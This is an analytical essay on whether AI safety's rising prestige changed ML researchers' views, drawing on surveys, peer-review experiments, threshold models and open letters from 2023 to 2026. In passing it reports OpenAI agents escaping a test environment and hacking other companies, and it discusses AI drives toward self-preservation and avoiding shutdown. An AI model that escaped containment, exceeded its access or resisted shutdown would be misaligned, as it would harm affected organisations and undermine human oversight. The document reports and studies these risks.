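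The difference between the two surveys' results could easily have other causes. ESPAI asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked about the most powerful models, which most researchers do not build. ESPAI invites authors at selective venues, but the Cybernews sample also included people who had only contributed to preprints, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The Cybernews poll also took place weeks after a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned with a warning about extinction, when the subject was getting wide news coverage. That could have changed researchers' opinions, or just which researchers were willing to answer a journalist's ten-minute questionnaire.

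The poll doesn't suggest that researchers' beliefs have changed greatly. Just over four in ten respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10 per cent chance. That is below the 51 per cent in ESPAI, though the poll's deadline should lower the answers. Asked for the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects. Fewer chose systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. If support for restraint has grown, much of that support may come from worries about what people will do with AI.

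### Which kinds of uptake rose

Of the five levels of uptake, wanting more safety research shows the clearest rise, mostly before 2022. The change in belief is less clear. Researchers took Russell's problem more seriously in 2022 than in 2016, but their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe did not rise between those years. The increase recorded in 2024 is small and could be due to a change in who replied.

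ESPAI's closest measure of researchers' willingness to consider the argument is a question about how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", as did 55 per cent in 2023. The question doesn't specify whose concerns, and many respondents probably thought of the general public. Even so, most respondents in 2023 still attributed such concerns largely to misunderstandings, a few months after some of the most famous people in the field had signed a statement on extinction. The mockery that David Krueger remembered from the early 2010s may well have faded, but no survey measured it at the time, so there is no baseline for comparison.

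No consistent series of surveys has tracked how well researchers know the arguments, either. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, few respondents said they knew safety research very well, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still found that many skilled ML researchers had little exposure to the field's core concepts. This makes it hard to attribute the rise in support for safety research to researchers having studied and accepted the arguments.

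None of these surveys tracked what respondents did afterwards. Preferences about pace are their closest measure of action, and those had changed only slightly by the end of 2024. Over the same period, safety's share of papers at the main conferences grew many times over. Researchers' work therefore changed far more than their recorded beliefs did, which is hard to explain if the risk argument persuaded most of the new authors to take up the topic.

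## Whether it matters who makes the argument

Surveys record what researchers believe but not why. One way AI safety's standing could change minds is by giving its arguments more credible speakers. A researcher who dismissed the risk argument when a philosopher made it might listen to the inventor of a method she uses every day. This would be a source effect, in which people receive an argument differently because of who makes it, not what it says. David Krueger recalls that in the 2010s his colleagues dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher and discounted Russell as someone from an older school of AI, which suggests such an effect. But his memories can't show whether those colleagues would have accepted the same arguments from someone else.

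### Two routes to persuasion

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the best-known account of source effects, the elaboration likelihood model, in the 1980s. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking an argument through. People on the "central route" weigh whether the premises are true and whether the conclusion follows, while people on the "peripheral route" rely on cues that are easy to judge, such as the speaker's prestige or the number of people who agree. The route someone mostly follows depends on whether they have the motive and the ability to think the argument through. An ML researcher usually has both when she reviews a paper in her own specialty, but she may have neither when she hears a short talk about superintelligence between two conference sessions.

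According to the model, attitudes people form by weighing the content last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more. If AI safety's standing works mainly as a cue, we would expect a lot of mild agreement but little change in what researchers do. That would fit the gap in the surveys between the risk researchers acknowledge when asked and the worries they name unprompted. However, prestige can also lead people to weigh the content, which is the model's central route. A busy researcher may read an argument because a famous name is attached to it, and then be persuaded by its content.

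### One paper under two names

Peer review can test whether an author's name affects how experts judge a paper, because an editor can send the same manuscript to many reviewers and change only the name on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two members of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith had a Nobel prize in economics and about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same university with 42 citations. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers who agreed to take part before they saw any name and then received the manuscript with Inoua's name, Smith's name or no name.

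| Reviewers' recommendation | Inoua's name | No name | Smith's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Accept, or ask for minor revisions | 10% | 24% | 59% |

Smith's name also raised the paper's scores on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. The reviewers could see the figures themselves, so they should have had little need to rely on the author's reputation. Huber and colleagues attributed the result to a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing about a person improves people's judgment of everything else about them. Reviewers with many citations were as susceptible as other reviewers.

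The name also affected whether people would look at the paper, but the effect was smaller. Among those who replied to the invitation, 39 per cent accepted when it named Smith, 31 per cent when it named nobody and 29 per cent when it named Inoua. If the risk argument worked in the same way, an eminent advocate would attract some extra readers and make readers judge it much more favourably. But one finance paper and an unusually large gap in fame are limited evidence for that conclusion.

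Evidence from computer science points in the same direction. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment on 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. Each paper had four reviewers, and only two of them could see who had written it. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63 if the paper had a famous author, by 1.58 if an author came from a top university and by 2.10 if one came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper had an even chance of a positive score from a reviewer who saw no names, its chance with a reviewer who did see them would be 62 per cent with a famous author and 68 per cent with an author from one of those companies.

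The company result matters for AI safety because much safety research comes from companies that are famous for their products, and that fame may lead reviewers to rate their papers more highly. But Tomkins and colleagues warn that they did not assign papers to reviewers at random. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names favoured top universities and companies. Some may have bid for a paper because they already liked its authors' earlier work.

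ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, now limits this effect by hiding authors' names from reviewers. It switched to double-blind review in 2018, according to *Does double-blind peer-review reduce bias?* (2021). *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022) reports that a study of 5,027 ICLR papers found that the most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly after the switch. Other things also changed at ICLR over that period, and Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) calls the reduction in bias smaller than one would hope. Still, an eminent author's name probably helps a risk argument more in a preprint, a talk or a social media post than in an anonymous submission.

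Not every experiment finds a source effect. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports a survey in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines each rated one abstract. Everyone in a discipline read the same text, but the authors' listed university and country varied. Prestige made almost no difference to the quality ratings. Any average effect was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a scale with a range of 16. None of the six disciplines was computer science, and nothing was at stake for the raters. The result does not contradict that of Huber and colleagues, who held the institution constant and varied the person. Perhaps a scientist's own record influences raters more than their university or country does. An abstract is also easier to judge unaided than a whole paper, so the raters may have had less reason to rely on prestige.

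### Prestige without persuasion

Prestige can also help an idea spread without making anyone judge it more favourably. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, traced five research topics through the 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. They found 241 cases in which a department took up one of the topics. In 88 of them (37 per cent), the department took it up by hiring someone who already worked on it, and in 81 per cent of those 88 the new hire came from a more prestigious university. That last figure is weak evidence about how ideas spread, since most academics in the field take jobs at universities less prestigious than the one that trained them.

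To test whether hiring mattered, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles of all the publications at random and counted how often topics would seem to arrive with a new colleague by chance. For four topics, the actual share that arrived this way was clearly higher. For deep learning, which transformed machine learning, it was 35 per cent against an expected 34, so there is no sign that its adoption depended on hiring. Existing staff may have found it attractive enough to take up on their own.

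The claim that prestige helps ideas spread comes from simulations. In these, each department that adopts an idea has a fixed chance of passing it to each department that has hired its graduates. Ideas that started at prestigious universities spread further, because other departments hire so many of those universities' graduates. The advantage was largest for weak ideas, since strong ones spread widely from almost anywhere. The simulations don't include deference to prestige, so a halo effect would add to this advantage.

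If AI safety spread in this way, then as it grew at leading universities and companies, people who already work on it would gradually join other departments. Average concern would rise because the mix of researchers had changed.

### When deference makes sense

Giving weight to who makes an argument can be reasonable, because nobody can check everything and a good track record is evidence. Even reviewers who have read the whole paper have some reason to look at the name, because their own verdicts are unreliable. In the experiment by Tomkins and colleagues, the correlation between the scores of two reviewers who judged the same paper without names was only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The risk argument is harder to check than most papers, since it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

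How much an endorsement should count depends on how much more likely the endorsement is if the argument is sound than if it isn't. Suppose a researcher gives the risk argument a 10 per cent chance of being sound, and then a colleague she respects endorses it. She thinks the colleague would endorse a sound argument of this kind 60 per cent of the time and an unsound one 20 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 such arguments, the colleague would endorse 60 of the 100 sound ones and 180 of the 900 unsound ones. So 60 of the 240 endorsed arguments would be sound, and she should raise her estimate from 10 to 25 per cent. The endorsement was three times as likely if the argument was sound, so her odds tripled from 1:9 to 3:9.

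Now suppose that endorsing the argument has become fashionable. The colleague would endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it were sound and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because signing a statement now carries little risk and associates him with respected people. Of 1,000 arguments, he would endorse 80 sound ones and 540 unsound ones. His signature should now raise her estimate only to about 13 per cent.

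These invented numbers show how a rise in standing can make endorsements both more common and less informative. A reasonable researcher should give more weight to people who risked losing respect by speaking up, or who had publicly held the opposite view, as Hinton and Bengio had. She should also give more weight to independent judgements. A second endorsement as informative as the first would raise her estimate from 25 to 50 per cent if the second colleague had made up his own mind, but would barely change it if he signed because the first one did.

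Unlike an endorsement, a refusal should change her estimate by the same amount in both cases. The colleague would decline to endorse a sound argument 40 per cent of the time and an unsound one 80 per cent of the time in the first case, and 20 and 40 per cent of the time in the second. Either way, a refusal is half as likely if the argument is sound, so it should lower her estimate from 10 to about 5 per cent. With these numbers, once the argument is in fashion, she learns more from an eminent researcher who still rejects it than from one who accepts it.

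This assumes that the colleague has relevant knowledge. Experience of training neural networks should help someone judge whether a system could learn a goal its makers did not intend. It is less clear that it helps them judge whether governments and companies would notice the problem in time. The survey paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* makes a similar point by quoting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that most AI researchers are experts in one branch of AI, which does not make them experts in safety.

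### Which texts ML researchers prefer

The peer-review experiments concern ordinary research, and a risk argument is more demanding for readers than a finance paper. Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed several introductions to AI risk to 28 ML researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The researchers rated how much they liked each introduction, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

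The respondents to Gates and Burns's survey most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML researcher at Berkeley. Next came a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language models, followed by pieces by Stuart Russell and by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The respondents tended to dislike texts by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith that are popular among effective altruists. In their comments, several asked to hear from AI researchers and objected to philosophy, speculation and appeals to fear. Gates and Burns concluded that ML researchers prefer technical texts written for them, usually by other ML researchers.

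That may be right, but the pilot doesn't separate the effect of the author from that of the style or the content. Steinhardt's series is mostly about how AI systems change in kind as they grow, and little of it deals with catastrophe. Readers could have liked it because they respected Steinhardt, because it was written in a style familiar to them, or because they had to accept less to agree with it. The high rating for Gates, who is not an AI researcher and spoke at length about existential risk, suggests that prestige isn't the whole explanation. However, the respondents knew that Gates was running the survey, and some may have rated Gates highly out of politeness. With so few respondents, small differences in rank mean little. Those who agreed to work through hours of such material were probably more patient with the subject than their colleagues, which may have raised all the ratings.

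One reader of the results suggested repeating the exercise with the authors' names swapped, so that a well-known ML researcher would appear to have written the texts that did badly. Huber and colleagues used this design, and it would measure the source effect directly. Gates thought that status probably did matter, but doubted that there would be enough money, time and access to researchers to test this.

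*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field, included a small randomised experiment. Each respondent read one of four passages: Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that left out existential risk. Before and after reading, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI. Their concern rose slightly, but neither the rise nor the differences between passages were statistically significant. They found Russell's passage the most convincing.

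Because Field assigned the passages at random, differences in how readers responded could not have come from readers choosing the passage that suited them. But each passage had its own author, style and content, so even if Russell's had clearly done best, that would not have shown that his name was the reason. Only 87 of the 111 respondents reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread. With groups that small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether arguments can change minds.

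### What a longer encounter does

Gates had earlier given researchers much more time, interviewing 97 people in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. The interviews included the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Many of those who disagreed expected normal development to solve the problem, or testing and oversight to catch it.

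Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who thinks ML researchers will respond to the argument itself. Gates had no reputation in machine learning that could have made the argument more persuasive, and a long conversation gives people the motive and opportunity to think. The effect also lasted for months, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts when people have weighed the content.

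The interviews still can't separate the effect of who made the argument from the effects of how it was made and what it said. Every researcher spoke to Gates, who was friendly and well prepared, and no comparison group spoke to Gates about something else. A "lasting effect" could include a sceptic who came away with better reasons for doubt. People who agree to discuss the future of AI with a stranger are likely to be more open to the topic than those who decline, so 51 per cent is probably too high for the field as a whole. The interviews also show a large gap between believing the arguments and acting on them. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 showed some interest, and nearly all of those wanted to learn more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Gates tended not to ask that question of people who had rejected the arguments,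 so even this share overstates interest among the researchers interviewed.

The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 was already far more worried about AI than ML researchers are. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose by about six points, to 56.9 per cent, though 61 per cent did not change their answer.

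People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or they may have deferred to a confident speaker on a question they couldn't judge. One speaker at one event isn't enough to tell which. There was no control group, the second survey followed immediately, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Most of the audience worked outside universities or had retired, so the result is at best a hint of how ML researchers would respond.

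### Ignorance and unconcern

If arguments work best on people who haven't heard them, it matters how many ML researchers still haven't. Field asked respondents how well they knew the thesis of instrumental convergence. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which understates how many had.

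The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned. The better people knew instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

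Field thinks this suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, getting researchers to read the arguments should raise their concern, and having a respected author make those arguments would be a good way to start. Gates's interviews offer some support, since many people reported a change after going through the arguments in detail.

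But unconcern could equally cause the ignorance. A researcher who is sure that human-level AI is a century away has no reason to learn the vocabulary of a field that studies its dangers. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. When 74 ML researchers described what they saw as the main misunderstandings behind worries about AI, many said that current systems were much narrower than they looked and that nobody knew how to build a general one (Grace, 2017). Grace suspected that AI researchers often assume that a danger decades away needs no attention yet. Teaching such people the term "instrumental convergence" would not address their reason for ignoring the danger.

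The correlation doesn't show which of these readings is right. It is also weak, since familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Some of it may come from the safety researchers in the sample (9 per cent), who know the terms professionally and were far more worried than anyone else. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied. The true correlation could be stronger than −0.23 if sceptics with no interest in the topic mostly ignored the email while those who knew the literature and wanted to argue with it replied, or weaker if worried people who had read little didn't reply.

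Researchers can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the thesis itself. Some of those unfamiliar with the term had evidently met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves.

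A researcher may not read about the dangers of AI because she thinks they are remote, and may go on thinking so because she hasn't read the arguments that might change her mind. An eminent colleague's endorsement could give her a reason to read them, even if it is poor evidence that the arguments are sound.

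## Endorsement by eminent researchers and the fading of stigma

An endorsement from an eminent colleague can also make it safer for researchers who already find the arguments worrying to say so. If many of them had been keeping quiet, AI safety's rising status could greatly increase the concern researchers express in public without changing what anyone believes.

### Private doubt and public silence

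*The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a 2022 forum post, offers an explanation for this silence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The post's author thought that ML researchers who came to take AGI seriously seldom told their peers because they feared sounding like weird outsiders and expected colleagues to hear an attack on the field or an attempt to lower its status. The author also thought that forecasting a technology, or holding back research because of its long-run effects, was foreign to most scientists.

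One commenter had worked in the AI laboratory of a large technology company, where bringing up AGI safety was a faux pas even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting, and also rude because it implied that work they cared about might do harm. Raising it lowered the speaker's status. The commenter concluded that most practitioners take their moral cues from their peers, so better arguments would achieve little. Another commenter attributed the stigma to the "AI winters", when interest in AI collapsed after researchers had promised too much. In this view, AGI had gained a reputation like that of nuclear fusion, and serious people avoided the subject.

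These accounts come from people who wanted more such conversations and may have mistaken disagreement for fear when colleagues changed the subject. One participant in the same discussion found the arguments for AI risk weak, and thought they were widely accepted in effective altruist discussions mostly because people who are already convinced are keener to discuss the subject. But the anonymous surveys suggest that some researchers did keep their worries to themselves. In 2016, when David Krueger could hardly start a conversation about AI risk, the median ESPAI respondent already gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 per cent chance.

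The way people raise the subject may add to the silence. A contributor to *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, another forum discussion, argued that listeners notice a speaker's shame. Someone who mentions the danger apologetically invites others to treat it as embarrassing, which gives the next person a reason to stay quiet.

### How silence breaks

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that small differences between people can matter a great deal in such a situation. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person sees the benefits of acting as greater than the costs and joins them. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose costs or benefits depend on how many others make it.

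Suppose ten researchers all privately think AI could cause a catastrophe. The first will say so even if nobody else does, so her threshold is 0. The second will speak once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, whose threshold is 9. The first researcher speaks, which prompts the second to speak, then the third, and so on until all ten have spoken.

Now suppose the second researcher is about to apply for a job and wants to hear two colleagues speak before he does. His threshold rises from 1 to 2, and nothing else changes. The first researcher still speaks, but no one else will speak after hearing only one colleague, so the other nine stay silent.

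Granovetter writes the process as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t, and F gives the share whose thresholds are met by that level of activity. The process stops when another step would add nobody. It stops at ten speakers in the first group and at one in the second, where only one person has a threshold of one or less.

The average threshold is 4.5 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, and the researchers' beliefs are the same in both. But someone who counted public statements would conclude that the first group was unanimous and that the second contained one eccentric. If the second researcher then gets his job and his threshold falls back to 1, nine more people will quickly speak up, though none of them will have changed their mind. This is why Granovetter warned that it is risky to infer individuals' dispositions from what a group does.

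His simple version counts every voice equally, but eminence would matter if people gave some voices more weight. If the others treat the first researcher's statement as equal to two ordinary ones, both colleagues with a threshold of 2 will speak, and the rest will follow.

The example exaggerates how easily such a process stalls. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces the fixed threshold with a probability. People have an even chance of acting when the level of activity exactly meets their threshold, and a smaller chance when it falls short. At the lower of the model's two main noise settings, a researcher who wants to hear two colleagues out of ten and has heard only one would have about a 12 per cent chance of speaking at each step. The stalled group has two such people, so the chance that at least one of them speaks is about 22 per cent per step.

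Macy and Evtushenko found that this much randomness made outcomes depend less on who happened to be in the group and more on how strongly its members wanted to act. A long silence is therefore better evidence of indifference than Granovetter's example suggests. If most ML researchers had strongly wanted to talk about extinction in 2016, one of the early public warnings would probably have led to many more.

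### Who goes first

In May 2021, the blogger Scott Alexander described a similar process, which he calls a "respectability cascade". It begins with a fairly common view that respectable people cannot voice. At first, only people with little reputation to lose say it openly. Everyone attacks them, but they survive, and this encourages slightly more respectable people to say the same. Eventually anyone can say it with only minor stigma. Alexander's examples include atheism and gay rights.

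The history of AI risk partly fits Alexander's account, since the argument spread from online forums and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and eventually reached the leaders of deep learning. But Alexander assumes that many people held the view from the beginning and were just afraid to say so, which was not true of all the eminent researchers who endorsed it later.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) treat a new school of thought as something like a social movement, whose members organise to change their field against resistance. They propose that such a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals are unhappy with the field's main tendencies. Its success then depends on resources such as funding, jobs and prestige, and on places where members can spend time with potential recruits. Members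 also have to present their ideas in ways that appeal to concerns people in the field already have.

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), then head of MIRI, Frickel said that many people believe the best new ideas drive science, and that this is largely mistaken. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but they succeed because their supporters build networks and alliances.

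AI safety fits Frickel and Gross's point about framing well, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" restated the worry as faults in ordinary ML systems. It is a poor match for their point about high-status founders, because the movement began among people with little standing in machine learning and existed for years before the field's leaders joined. Muehlhauser describes the propositions as a starting point drawn from case studies, so one poor fit does not refute them, but it does suggest that eminent supporters did more to make AI safety acceptable in ML than to start it.

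### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In interviews that spring, he explained that large language models had changed his view of how digital systems compare with brains. The models seemed to hold far more knowledge than any person while having far fewer connections than a brain, which suggested they might have a better way of learning. Many copies of a model can also learn different things and share them at once, whereas people pass on knowledge slowly, through language.

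Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He too gave the speed of progress as a reason. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a talk in which he said that AI researchers had expected to need decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years. He worries most about the step from systems that answer questions to systems that act.

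Bengio has also written on his website about why he resisted the argument for so long. He had known it for years, partly through his students, but the danger seemed remote and the benefits of AI close. He also came to think that he had been protecting himself, because he wanted to feel good about his life's work and it was painful to consider that it might do enormous harm. ChatGPT made the danger seem near enough that he could no longer put the question off.

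If Bengio remembers this correctly, he had avoided becoming worried, rather than hiding a worry from his colleagues. The threshold model doesn't cover this case, because it takes people's preferences as given and predicts only when they will act on them. Other researchers may have done the same as Bengio. For them, a famous colleague's change of mind could remove an excuse for not thinking about the matter, as well as make it safer to speak.

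Hinton and Bengio were unusually free to speak. Hinton was 75 and had just left his job, and Bengio was a professor with a secure reputation. Granovetter expected tenured teachers to join a strike sooner than untenured ones for the same reason. Hinton's and Bengio's views therefore don't show what a doctoral student or a company engineer thought in 2023. Their reasons for changing their minds also concerned what AI systems could do, so even their own conversions are poor evidence that AI safety's status changes minds.

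### What people were willing to sign

Open letters give a broader picture because more people sign them, but they differ greatly in what they commit signatories to, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out.

| Statement | What signatories supported | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | General principles for beneficial AI | Researchers and heads of AI laboratories, including sceptics such as Yann LeCun |
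| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training the most powerful systems | Bengio, Russell and Musk, but almost no other head of an AI company |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Making extinction risk a global priority, without specific restrictions | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio and four other Nobel laureates, but very few staff of leading AI companies |
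| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Government support for tools that could slow AI progress later | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies on the first day |

Company leaders signed when a statement warned of a grave danger and asked for nothing specific, but did not sign when it asked them to stop. Whether someone signed therefore reflects what the statement requested at least as much as that person's view of the risk.

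The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, one purpose was to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts" who take the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who learns that a hundred colleagues share her worry can also assume that they know about one another, so she risks less by mentioning it. The organisers were trying to start the process that Granovetter modelled.

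They seem to have succeeded among eminent researchers. After May 2023, nobody could plausibly claim that only philosophers and amateurs worried about extinction. However, the statement doesn't show how many researchers saw it and declined to sign. Public expressions of concern had risen sharply, but a few months later ESPAI's anonymous survey, the best available measure of private belief, found that the chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome had stayed the same or fallen.

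### The July 2026 letter

Employees' signatures reflect rank-and-file opinion more closely than those of laureates and chief executives. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories of the October 2025 call for a ban. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared nine months later, on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

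The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a "real risk" that the systems' capabilities would outgrow people's ability to understand or control them. Hundreds of people who build such systems therefore put their names to a version of the risk argument. But they asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

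The wording allowed people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

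Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the phrase "emerging risks" because he suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while signatories meant the possible end of humanity. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, agreed that the text was ambiguous but approved, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatories. In the threshold model, vague wording lowers everyone's threshold for signing, but it also makes each signature weaker evidence that the person believes the risk argument.

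Zvi quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages don't measure how many employees are worried. Both the staff totals and the list of signatories include people in sales and recruitment, and some employees might not have seen the letter or might have disliked its request. Zvi also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 per cent of the best-known names signed. Still, most employees had not signed the letter, even at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed it.

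Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. This is unusually direct evidence that some people who are concerned still won't say so publicly, though those who work at companies may be wary of the press or bound by their employer's rules rather than afraid of ridicule from colleagues.

After the organisers published more than a thousand signatures, the total rose by 17 per cent in five days, reaching 1,324 (Willison, 2026) by 2 August. If fear of standing alone had been the main obstacle to signing, the increase should have been much larger. But the organisers had gathered most signatures before publication, and company employees who feared standing alone may already have signed after hearing which of their colleagues had agreed.

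Several signatories saw the letter this way. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, thought its main value was in making people aware that others also felt a need for coordination. Employees of Google and OpenAI had used the same reasoning in a letter about military uses of AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

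The timing has a rival explanation. On 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Everyone in the industry got this news at once. Krueger, whom Nolan also interviewed, guessed that many signatories had a general unease with many causes.

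### The warnings of September 2026

In September several leading researchers went further than the letter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the same week Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and others publicly backed him. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.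 Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

Most of these people had worried about AI for years, but they had come to expect the danger sooner and were willing to describe it more bluntly. Employees of a leading company were now saying in public that its products might cause human extinction, and they kept their jobs. Ten years earlier, a researcher who said this even in casual conversation could lose colleagues' respect.

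Coxon claimed that executives choose moderate words for the press and express fear in private. If so, industry leaders still understated their beliefs in public, even though stigma among ML researchers should matter least to them. Executives have other reasons for restraint, such as investors and regulators. Outsiders cannot check the conversations behind his claim, but Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, confirmed that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone.

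Two remarks in the same exchange suggest that junior staff are less worried than their leaders. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that at Anthropic "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to International Business Times. Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in what was at stake. Both gave personal impressions, and ESPAI found little relation between seniority and concern among ML authors in general. But at these two companies, the warnings of famous people may well overstate how worried the average engineer is.

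### The eminent sceptics

A junior researcher could not settle the question by deferring to the most eminent people, because they disagree. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has consistently rejected the argument. He holds that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, that language models lack the understanding of the physical world they would need to become dangerous, and that engineers will design safe objectives into later systems. He dismisses percentages such as Hinton's as gut feelings. Hinton agrees, and has said that anybody who gives such a probability is making a wild guess.

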